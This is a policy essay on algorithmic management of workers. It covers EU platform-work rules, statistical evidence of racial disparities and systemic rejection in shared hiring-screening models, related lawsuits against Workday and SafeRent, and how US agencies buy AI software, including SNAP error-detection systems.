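Probably the strongest argument for algorithmic management is that software applies the same rule to everyone, whereas a supervisor can give the best shifts to friends. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, the paper behind the OECD's figures, lists more consistent and objective decisions among the potential gains, alongside productivity. Managers in the US commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, but those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias. A rule can also be applied consistently and still be unfair. For example, software that ignores stopped conveyors will penalise every picker who works near a faulty one.

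Monitoring can also protect people. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* cites research in which monitoring gave women gig workers a greater sense of safety.

For the average European worker, algorithmic management is only very weakly associated with worse conditions. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, the correlation between the number of such practices and a worker's autonomy was −0.05, which means that one explains a quarter of 1% of the variation in the other. The correlation with stress was 0.01. But two groups report more stress, less autonomy and less flexible hours: the roughly 7% of workers whose employers track them physically and use software to direct their work, and another 2% who face every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management at once. A further 9%, mostly in offices, have employers that monitor their computer activity and use software to evaluate them. They are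 no worse off than average and earn rather more.

*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which uses the same survey, found the links with lower autonomy and more intense work almost exclusively in central and eastern EU countries. It argues that labour institutions protect workers further west. That is plausible, but the countries differ in many other ways.

Studies of health show a similar contrast between physical jobs and work in general. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* compared drivers and warehouse workers by their exposure to algorithmic management, adjusting for other differences between them. Psychological distress was 2.12 times as common among highly exposed workers as among those with little or no exposure, accidents were 1.92 times as common, and pain was 1.54 times as common.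 Moderately exposed workers fell in between on all three.

The link is much smaller across the whole workforce. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* analysed answers from 27,242 workers about three functions: monitoring, task allocation and performance evaluation. The odds of reporting a given health problem were 6–11% higher with each additional function, which makes them 19–37% higher for someone subject to all three than for someone subject to none.

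Both studies measured workers at only one point in time, so neither can establish that the software caused the problems. Employers may introduce it mainly in jobs that were already exhausting, in which case the figures overstate its effect. The larger study may also understate the effect, because it controlled for known sources of stress at work. If the software harms people partly by creating that stress, the controls remove some of the harm from the estimate. A better study would measure workers' health before and after an employer introduces the software, and compare the change with that of similar workers whose employers don't use it.

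There is less evidence about pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) criticises earlier experiments for using hypothetical evaluations that didn't affect anyone's wages. It found that workers managed by AI accepted lower pay without losing motivation. If that holds in real workplaces, an employer could cut pay through software and hear fewer complaints than if a human manager had done it, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that workers think the system is fair. Other research points to more resentment. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay, cites work in which people judged algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than those of human managers. It also cites a study of couriers for Wolt, a food delivery company, who found its management less harsh than Uber's, so the harshness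 depends a good deal on how a company designs and uses the software.

### Consultation and bargaining

One warehouse picker's scans can affect another's target, and neither can easily refuse alone, so it makes sense for workers to agree or object as a group. In consultation, the employer explains its plans and listens, but can go ahead regardless. Bargaining gives workers more power because the employer needs the agreement of a union or another elected body. Either way, the result binds workers who disagree with it, so it is a substitute for individual consent.

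Consultation is common but often superficial. Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers or their representatives, though TUAC points out that they mainly consulted managers. Participants in the Australian research described consultation as a "box-ticking exercise". According to a Finnish survey summarised by FEPS, a European think tank, employers can prevent the negative effects by making workers aware of how they use the software. Yet fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt able to influence its decisions.

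Workers have stronger rights in Germany, where they can elect a works council. An employer that has one needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Physical tracking combined with direction by software is generally more common in countries with a lot of manufacturing, but Germany has little of it despite its large manufacturing sector. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that works councils may be the reason, citing several case-based studies in which councils played a key role in limiting monitoring and algorithmic management.

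The survey figures fit that account. Only 5% of German workers reported monitoring by camera, compared with 14% across the EU and 39% in Poland. But 41% reported digital tracking of their hours, slightly above the EU average of 37%. German workplaces seem to have accepted time tracking but kept out much of the more intrusive monitoring. Works councils may not be the only reason, because German law also restricts monitoring, and camera monitoring is just as rare in Austria and Sweden.

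Across the EU, workers in unionised workplaces were somewhat more likely to report algorithmic management, even after researchers accounted for industry, occupation and firm size. This may be because unions keep their members better informed about the software their employer uses, or because unions accept software in return for limits on it.

Workers can also act together to find out what the software is doing. Researchers and non-profit worker groups built the Shipt Calculator, a tool that let workers for the delivery service Shipt pool their pay records. A large collection of records can show patterns in how a company sets pay that are hard to see in one person's pay slips.

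Software can also weaken collective action, because workers who strike can lose future work without any manager deciding to punish them. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the food delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders through a system that cut their access to shifts after they missed work, even when the reason was illness or a strike.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's main law on algorithmic management covers only people who work through digital platforms, of whom there are about 43 million. They are subject to far more monitoring than most employees. In a survey that Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes, three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens. (Eurofound is the EU agency that studies working conditions.)

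The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that someone is an employee if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and how those systems rate their performance. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can obtain human review of significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and give workers a private channel to communicate and organise. The Directive bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

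Under these rules, a worker could learn what the software records, ask a person to look at a bad rating and have a representative question a new target before it takes effect. She would still have no general right to refuse the software.

All but four EU countries missed the December 2, 2026 deadline to put the Directive into national law, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive.

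Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft by the start of December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) records that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government for a bill in September.

The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments, so workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until it is part of national law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Existing laws cover some of the same conduct. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

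Even with full compliance, the rules on platform work would not cover a warehouse picker unless she gets her work through a platform. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) argues that the policy debate should extend to workers like her, whose ordinary employers manage them much as an app would. The German government does not currently plan to extend the rules beyond platform work.

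## Shared screening systems and scores that travel

A worker who quits because of her employer's software has to apply for jobs elsewhere, and several of those employers may screen her with models from a single vendor. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues note that in May 2023 HireVue supplied algorithms to more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and to eight of the ten largest US federal agencies.

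Vendors rarely let outsiders study their results. Pymetrics did, under an agreement that allowed it to remove confidential information but not to block or alter the findings. Its data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

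### From a game to a recommendation

After applying to an employer, the applicant plays 12 or 16 short online games on the pymetrics platform. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith's (2026) interview with the researchers, describes a game in which she pops balloons, which is meant to measure her tolerance for risk. Other games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning ability. The software converts how she played into numbers, called features, which do not include her name or résumé.

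A model then scores the features. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees. With a cut-off score of 0.5, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications on average.

The employer decides whom to interview, but the average position attracted 2,404 applications, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at anyone the model did not recommend. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat those applicants as rejected. That is reasonable at such volumes, though they do not know what recruiters did. Some clients saw a red-yellow-green system or five tiers instead of a yes or no. In other research, with fewer applications to read, recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18–31% of the time.

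Twelve of Pymetrics's games are the same for every position. The company stores the features from an applicant's games and reuses them if she applies to any other client within 330 days. If she played badly because she had a fever, those results will count against her in the later applications, even at employers she had not heard of when she played.

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used, linking 142 pairs of employers. Someone who applies to two companies with the same model gets the same score from both, so the second application isn't a new evaluation. But very few people in the data applied to two companies that shared a model. Far more often, an applicant's scores came from different models that gave similar weight to the same stored features.

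### The four-fifths rule

US federal guidelines from 1978 include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. A group's impact ratio is the share of its applicants who are selected, divided by the share selected in the group with the highest selection rate. A ratio below 0.8 fails the rule.

A low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply, so Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the gap was also statistically significant. If the most successful group has *m* applicants and a selection rate of *t*, and the other group has *n* applicants and a rate of *s*, the test statistic is

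*z* = (*t* − *s*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*)],

where *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The gap is significant if *z* is at least 1.96.

In an invented case, a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 22 of 50 Black applicants (44%). The impact ratio is 0.73 and *z* is 2.04, so the position shows adverse impact. With half as many applicants in each group and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.73 but *z* falls to 1.44, and the position passes. A small employer may never have enough applicants to fail the test, however biased its model is.

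Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Without correction for this, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. A standard correction lowers that to 10.6%, the researchers' main figure.

Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it is not proof of illegal discrimination. The employer can respond by showing that the screening is related to the job and necessary for the business.

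### Why averages hid the disparities

Pymetrics had already checked its models by pooling the results from all positions and employers, and reported no disparities large enough to attract legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they pooled the results. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But the guidelines apply to one job at a time, and when the researchers tested each position separately, they found disparities large enough to attract scrutiny.

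| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions showing adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The last column covers the positions with adverse impact. It counts how many more of a group's applications the models would have recommended there if they had selected that group at the same rate as the most successful group. Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position that showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Differences by sex were much rarer, and under 2% of positions showed adverse impact on women.

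Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the discrepancy with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. The example makes the principle clear, but real reversals that large seem to have been unusual, since hardly any positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. Dilution by positions with little disparity is enough to explain the pooled figure. If Black applicants sent a quarter of their applications to positions with an impact ratio of 0.70 and the rest to positions with a ratio of 0.97, and white applicants did equally well everywhere, the pooled ratio would be about 0.90.

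Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people did, so they expect their counts to be too low. That is probably right for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

Nobody knows what caused the disparities. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith she guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, someone at the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learned from employers' existing staff, who may not have been diverse. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and an earlier study that it funded confirmed this for seven models. But a model can pass such a check during development and still produce disparities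 among the people who later apply.

Bana also said that buyers tend to take an audit at face value. An employer that read pymetrics' pooled results would have learned very little about the model screening its own applicants. (The official guidance on New York City's bias-audit law appears to tell auditors to pool data in the same way.)

### Rejection from every position

Systemic rejection means that an applicant is rejected from every position they applied to. Among people who applied to ten positions, the pymetrics models rejected 4% from all ten.

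If 41.8% of applicants are rejected for each position and the decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.418^10, or about 0.02%. The observed rate is roughly 250 times as high.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because some positions have much higher rejection rates than others. If half of the applicants applied only to positions with a 20% rejection rate, and the other half only to positions with a 63.6% rate, the average would still be 41.8%. But independent decisions would then reject 0.54% of applicants from all ten positions, more than 30 times the simple figure. Nearly all of them would have applied to the selective positions.

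Bommasani and colleagues use a baseline that allows for this. For each applicant, they multiply together the rejection rates of the positions she actually applied to, and then take the average over all applicants:

baseline = average of (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the recommendation rates at one applicant's *k* positions. This is the share of people who would face rejection everywhere if each position kept its own rejection rate but decided independently of the rest. In a simulation that the researchers ran with the same models, the baseline first fell below 0.1% at ten models, which is what one would expect if each rejected about half of applicants. Measured against 0.1%, the observed 4% is about 40 times too high instead of 250. This is a rough guide, because the simulation covers different combinations of applicants and models from the real applications.

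The evidence is also firmer for people who applied to fewer positions. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions were independent, 3% would be rejected from all four at the average rejection rate, or 6% if each position rejected half its applicants. Systemic rejection exceeded the researchers' baseline at every number of applications, and their statistical test almost rules out chance as the explanation.

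It is harder to show that the shared vendor is responsible. Some applicants are weaker than others, and separate recruiters would tend to reject the same weak applicants. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of those companies probably used screening software, but they are unlikely to have shared one vendor. Systemic rejection in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, the expected rate was 33.3% and the observed rate was 28.9%.

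The comparison has a serious weakness because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for every company to turn down. Real applicants vary much more, so their rejections would probably be correlated even if every company used its own recruiters and no software. The reuse of features is a better reason to think the vendor contributes to the correlation, since one session of games feeds into every score. A fairer test would follow the same real people through several unrelated screening systems.

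Sharing a screening model can concentrate wrongful rejections on the same people without increasing the total. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the employers' mistakes are independent, almost no suitable applicant is rejected by all ten. If the employers share one model, all ten reject the same 20%, who may then face long unemployment. The average suitable applicant gets two wrong rejections in either case.

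This objection to monoculture depends on the rejections being mistakes. If an applicant cannot do any of the ten jobs, ten rejections are the right result. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of the models' validity, meaning whether people with higher scores do the job better. They therefore cannot tell how many of the applicants rejected everywhere would have been good at the work.

### If applicants applied everywhere

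Software gives the same output for the same input, so researchers can find out how people would have fared at jobs they never applied for. Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their data through 495 models. Results were available for 939 of them because the company's systems had changed over the years.

Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models, or about 11%, so pymetrics had not, in effect, put anyone in the sample on a universal blacklist. But if that person's job search involved ten of the models, chosen at random, they would have about a one-in-three chance of getting no recommendations.

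Because nobody applies for every job, a more realistic version of the analysis let each applicant apply to the models that had actually assessed them, plus any model that had assessed someone who shared one of those models with them. This raised the average number of models available to each applicant from 1.23 to 145. Systemic rejection then fell below 0.1% only when people applied to 25 models, compared with ten if decisions were independent. People could need to apply for more than 25 positions, since two positions can use the same model, and success would only mean that a recruiter might consider them.

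Bana advises jobseekers to apply widely, across roles, industries and places, because more applications through the same screening process do not lead to a new evaluation. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, since applicants seldom know which vendor an employer uses until the employer sends them the test.

### Human recruiters are biased too

Defenders of screening software can fairly reply that recruiters also discriminate. In the experiment with fictitious applications, Kline, Rose and Walters found that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The pymetrics figure of 10.6% is higher, but that doesn't show that recruiters are better than the models. The economists varied the names on comparable applications, whereas the pymetrics figure compares groups of real people who may have differed in other ways.

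The pymetrics data do not include what the same employers would have done without the software, so they cannot show that Black applicants would have fared better without it. Other research is mixed. A 2020 working paper by MIT researchers, mentioned by HR Dive, found that employers could design hiring algorithms to improve both the diversity and the quality of the applicants they select. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory judgements than people working alone. Bommasani told Smith that he does not want to discourage the use of AI in hiring, given how many applications employers now receive.

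The reply is therefore a good argument against assuming that unaided recruiters would be fairer, but it does little to justify any particular model, because a different one might do the same job with smaller disparities. It also leaves out how correlated the decisions are. Ten prejudiced recruiters at ten companies will not all dislike the same things, so an applicant rejected by one company may have better luck at the next. That is less likely when the companies share a model.

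One clear advantage of software over recruiters is that it is easier to test. No company could get its recruiters to judge 939 people for 495 jobs, but pymetrics could do so by rerunning its models. Bana recommends that employers regularly let randomly selected applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they do. This would show whether low scorers really perform worse.

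### *Mobley v. Workday*

The plaintiffs suing Workday have had to seek this kind of evidence through the courts, with limited success. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data. She ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

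US laws against hiring discrimination apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not the prospective employer of any of these applicants. Mobley argues that Workday is still liable because it acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the court let the claims proceed on this theory (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). If he wins, a vendor could be held liable for a discriminatory pattern across hundreds of employers that no single employer could detect from its own applicants.

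The case has since grown. *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the court again allowed claims of disparate impact, which do not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. In June the court let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. It also allowed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer. She alleges, according to HR Dive, that the screening picked up patterns of medical leave, treatment and recovery. Software could in that way disadvantage people for an illness even if it never receives their diagnosis.

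The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday replied on November 10 that these classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the three features in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. The features are Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which both compare applications with a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

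Workday in effect denies that its customers form a monoculture, and the pymetrics results bear on that claim. Pymetrics trained separate models on different employers' staff, yet the models still rejected the same people more often than independent decisions would, so separate training does not rule out a common effect. However, adverse impact on Black applicants appeared at only about one position in ten, so evidence about a vendor as a whole may do little to show whether a particular applicant encountered a biased model. The court will consider group claims at the March 2027 hearing.

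Private lawsuits like this one matter more because the federal regulator is retreating. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025–2029 shifts away from disparate impact. The agency's agenda also projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive rules in the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to the National Law Review. Applicants could still sue, but they would have to gather the evidence themselves.

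### A tenant's score

Landlords also buy scores from shared vendors. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with references showing she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. She also had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered much of the rent. The management company turned her down because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm. When she tried to appeal, the management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

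In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Louis and others argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic tenants by giving too much weight to credit history and ignoring the value of vouchers. SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions, much as Workday says employers do, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the claims under housing discrimination law to proceed.

A tenant's score can follow her differently from an applicant's performance in the pymetrics games, because scores from different vendors may draw on the same credit file. An old debt can then count against her with each landlord. Credit scores also follow people from lender to lender, and in a 2023 case about the German firm SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing one can itself be an automated decision. Correcting an error in the file helps with every later application, but it would not have resolved Louis's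 main complaint, which was about how the software weighed information that might have been accurate.

SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the agreement in November 2024. Because the case settled, no court decided whether SafeRent's scores discriminated. The company also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with housing vouchers unless an outside organisation had validated the score. The settlement does not bind other vendors, so a landlord can still turn down a voucher-holder based on a different company's score.

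## Purchasing, bundled features and payment terms

A landlord who buys tenant scores also adopts the vendor's judgement of how much an old debt should count. Public agencies adopt similar judgements when they buy software, usually through procurement, the process of specifying, buying and renewing a product or service. Procurement officials look mainly for a fair price and honest competition, and may not notice that they are also deciding how the agency will treat the public.

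### Policy choices in an ordinary purchase

Suppose a state agency wants software to check applications for food assistance before it pays benefits. The agency first describes the need. "Pay every eligible family the right amount" covers eligible families that the agency wrongly turns away, while "reduce incorrect payments" does not. The agency then writes a specification that turns the need into something vendors can measure. If the specification asks for software that finds overpayments, vendors will compete on how many they find.

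The next step is the tender, in which vendors submit bids and officials compare them. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, point out that US rules generally let only losing bidders challenge the result. Under those rules, a family that the software will check has no standing to object.

After the award, somebody configures the software. Say it estimates the probability *p* that an application contains an error, and a caseworker re-examines every application above a cut-off. Let *c* be the cost of a check and *m* the amount that the agency saves by finding an error. A check is worth making if

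*p* × *m* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *m*.

If a check takes $30 of staff time and finding an error saves $300, the cut-off is 10%. But a check may also cost the family $45 in lost wages while they collect payslips. An agency that counts this cost has a *c* of $75 and a cut-off of 25%, so it checks far fewer families. Choosing between these cut-offs means deciding whether the family's time matters, but the settings screen shows only a number in a box, which the vendor may already have filled in.

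When the contract comes up for renewal, the agency will have figures on the overpayments it asked the vendor to find. It will probably have none on eligible families who gave up when it asked for more documents. The vendor may also have replaced the model, in which case the agency would be renewing one it never tested.

### The argument for treating procurement as policymaking

A US federal agency that makes policy by regulation usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons. Contracts and internal management are exempt from those procedures. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that agencies therefore make policy through software without the deliberation the law would otherwise require. They blame a "procurement mindset", in which officials treat a machine-learning model as equipment for an already defined task.

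Police used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, to help identify suspects. Its default confidence threshold for a match was 80%, although Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for many police uses. Using the default setting, researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union found that the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. A disproportionate number of the 28 were Black or Latino. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, and data can't settle how many innocent suspects are acceptable for each extra true match.

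A model's assumptions can matter as much as its threshold. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) barred several grocery stores serving East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because software had flagged their sales as signs of fraud. The flagged patterns included large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. A reporter found innocent explanations. Women without cars shopped together and bought a lot at once, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. The system's designers had in effect assumed that honest shoppers everywhere buy food in much the same way.

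Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to bring in technical experts, give reasons for such choices and let the public take part. They also recommend "contestable design", software that exposes its value-laden settings so that people can question and change them. Consulting the public on every setting would further delay federal purchasing, which is already slow, so the proposal is more workable if agencies reserve the full process for settings that limit their later discretion or involve a choice between values. That would include the cut-off for checking a family's application but not the colour of the warning label.

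Caseworkers who recheck files on a hunch also apply a cut-off, but an unwritten one. Software at least produces a number that people could debate, if the agency knows and publishes it.

### The federal purchasing memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), gives US federal agencies fairly detailed instructions for buying AI. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals from that date.

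The memo covers most of the steps above. Agencies must convene a team with varied expertise and judge early whether a system is likely to involve high-impact AI, the federal category for uses that must meet minimum risk-management practices. They must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must allow regular monitoring, and the vendor should not have access to the data the agency uses for independent tests. Where practicable, agencies should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system.

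The government wanted AI purchasing to be faster as well as safer. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. His complaint is fair if slow purchasing leaves claimants waiting on old systems.

M-25-22 would have addressed some of the problems that Mulligan and Bamberger describe, such as an agency buying a model without testing it. However, it leaves the choice of a threshold to the agency and its vendor. It suggests that agencies seek feedback from users, programme managers and "other relevant stakeholders", but does not require them to consult the people affected. It also doesn't bind states, which run many benefit programmes.

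### Secrecy, free trials and very low prices

Vendors often claim trade secrecy over how their models work, which protects them from competitors but also keeps the public from checking the models. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programmes to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most of the agencies did not have the algorithm, so they could not have explained it to an applicant.

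M-25-22 deals with only part of this problem. Under it, a contract must not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how a vendor tests its product or what the tests found. This helps other officials in the agency but not the public. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records about an AI programme in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older and some disabled people. The suit concerned an unanswered request rather than a vendor's claim of secrecy, but patients were just as uninformed.

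A very low price can also reduce scrutiny. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that they could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Within weeks, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. An official who requests $5 million for a tool has to show that it is worth the money, but when it costs $1 there is almost no spending to justify, and the official has to explain any hesitation to adopt it instead.

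The price is also a small part of the cost. If 10,000 employees each spend two hours learning a chatbot, at $50 an hour, the agency has put $1 million of staff time into a tool it bought for a dollar. When the offer ends, it has to decide whether to pay the full price. M-25-22 addresses this risk of dependence on a vendor at length.

The GSA has a reasonable defence. Cheap access lets agencies try several rival products before they spend heavily on one, and an official chatbot with security controls is probably better than the consumer versions that many public workers already use on their own. A general chatbot also does not decide claims unless somebody uses it for that. But that use may begin without a formal decision, because the agency has already made the purchase that would have prompted one.

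The same problem is more acute with free pilots, because an agency that pays nothing may not need a tender. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government* raises the question of how local governments can review AI proposals that may bypass the usual solicitation process. A city could have its purchasing staff log every free trial and set an end date for it, so that the trial does not become routine without anyone noticing.

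### AI in software already owned

Many organisations get AI without asking for it because a vendor adds it to something they already use. In January 2025 Google built its Gemini features into the business versions of Workspace, its email and document package. It raised the price of one common plan from $12 to $14 per user a month, including for customers who did not want the features. The GSA's agreement with Microsoft that September let agencies that already had the company's G5 licence use its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months.

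M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Agencies are to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that suggests text would probably be exempt unless staff use it mainly for its AI features. Case-management software made specially for government would fall under the memo.

Agencies need some exemption like this, or they would have to run a risk review on every spell checker. But an ordinary product can still affect a claimant. The summary that left out why she missed an appointment could come from a meeting tool her agency has owned for years. For contracts the memo does cover, agencies "should consider" requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features. An agency that decides against this may not learn about a new feature until its staff come across it.

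An update that switches on an AI feature by default also changes who has to act. The organisation has the feature until somebody notices and turns it off, whereas it would have AI sold separately only if somebody decided to buy it.

### Food assistance and the price of errors

Funders can push agencies towards AI too. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. States run it, but the federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, will make states with high payment error rates pay part of that cost. A payment counts as an error if it is more than $58 too high or too low, as a Kentucky official explains in K105's *Feds will fully cover Kentucky SNAP benefits into 2028 fiscal year*.

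| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits it must pay | Annual cost if benefits total $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

The national error rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to the USDA (2026). A state with that rate and $1 billion in benefits would save $50 million a year by lowering its rate to just below 10%, and $150 million by lowering it below 6%.

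Payments are due to start on October 1, 2027 in most states. On December 6, 2026, leaders of the agriculture committees in Congress released a bipartisan farm bill that would postpone them until fiscal 2030 (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026). Congress has not yet passed the bill. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, opposes the delay (Times Republican, *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*, 2026).

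States have responded by buying software. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the firm SAS that gives each potential error a risk score. West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Michigan uses a system called MiCARA to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. Officials in all three states say caseworkers still make the decisions.

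These sums are tiny compared with the penalties. If a $1 million system has a 2% chance of moving the state in the table down one band for one year, the expected saving equals the price. A state can therefore sensibly buy software with little evidence that it works, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems as "untested". The vendor, SAS, has noticed the opportunity, and its press release quotes an employee who had spent three months visiting dozens of states and said a "nice-to-have" had rapidly become a "must-have".

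The early results are modest. MiCARA reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 a case. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly. SAS reported that its system helped Nevada find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months, and the state says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. Neither state has published a comparison with similar cases that staff checked without the software, which would be needed to tell whether the AI helped.

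Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions* explains that a state's share for 2028 depends on its error rate for fiscal 2025 or 2026, whichever it chooses, and that its share for 2029 depends on its 2026 rate. Because fiscal 2025 and 2026 are over, a system that starts work in early 2027 cannot lower a state's bill before fiscal 2030 under current law.

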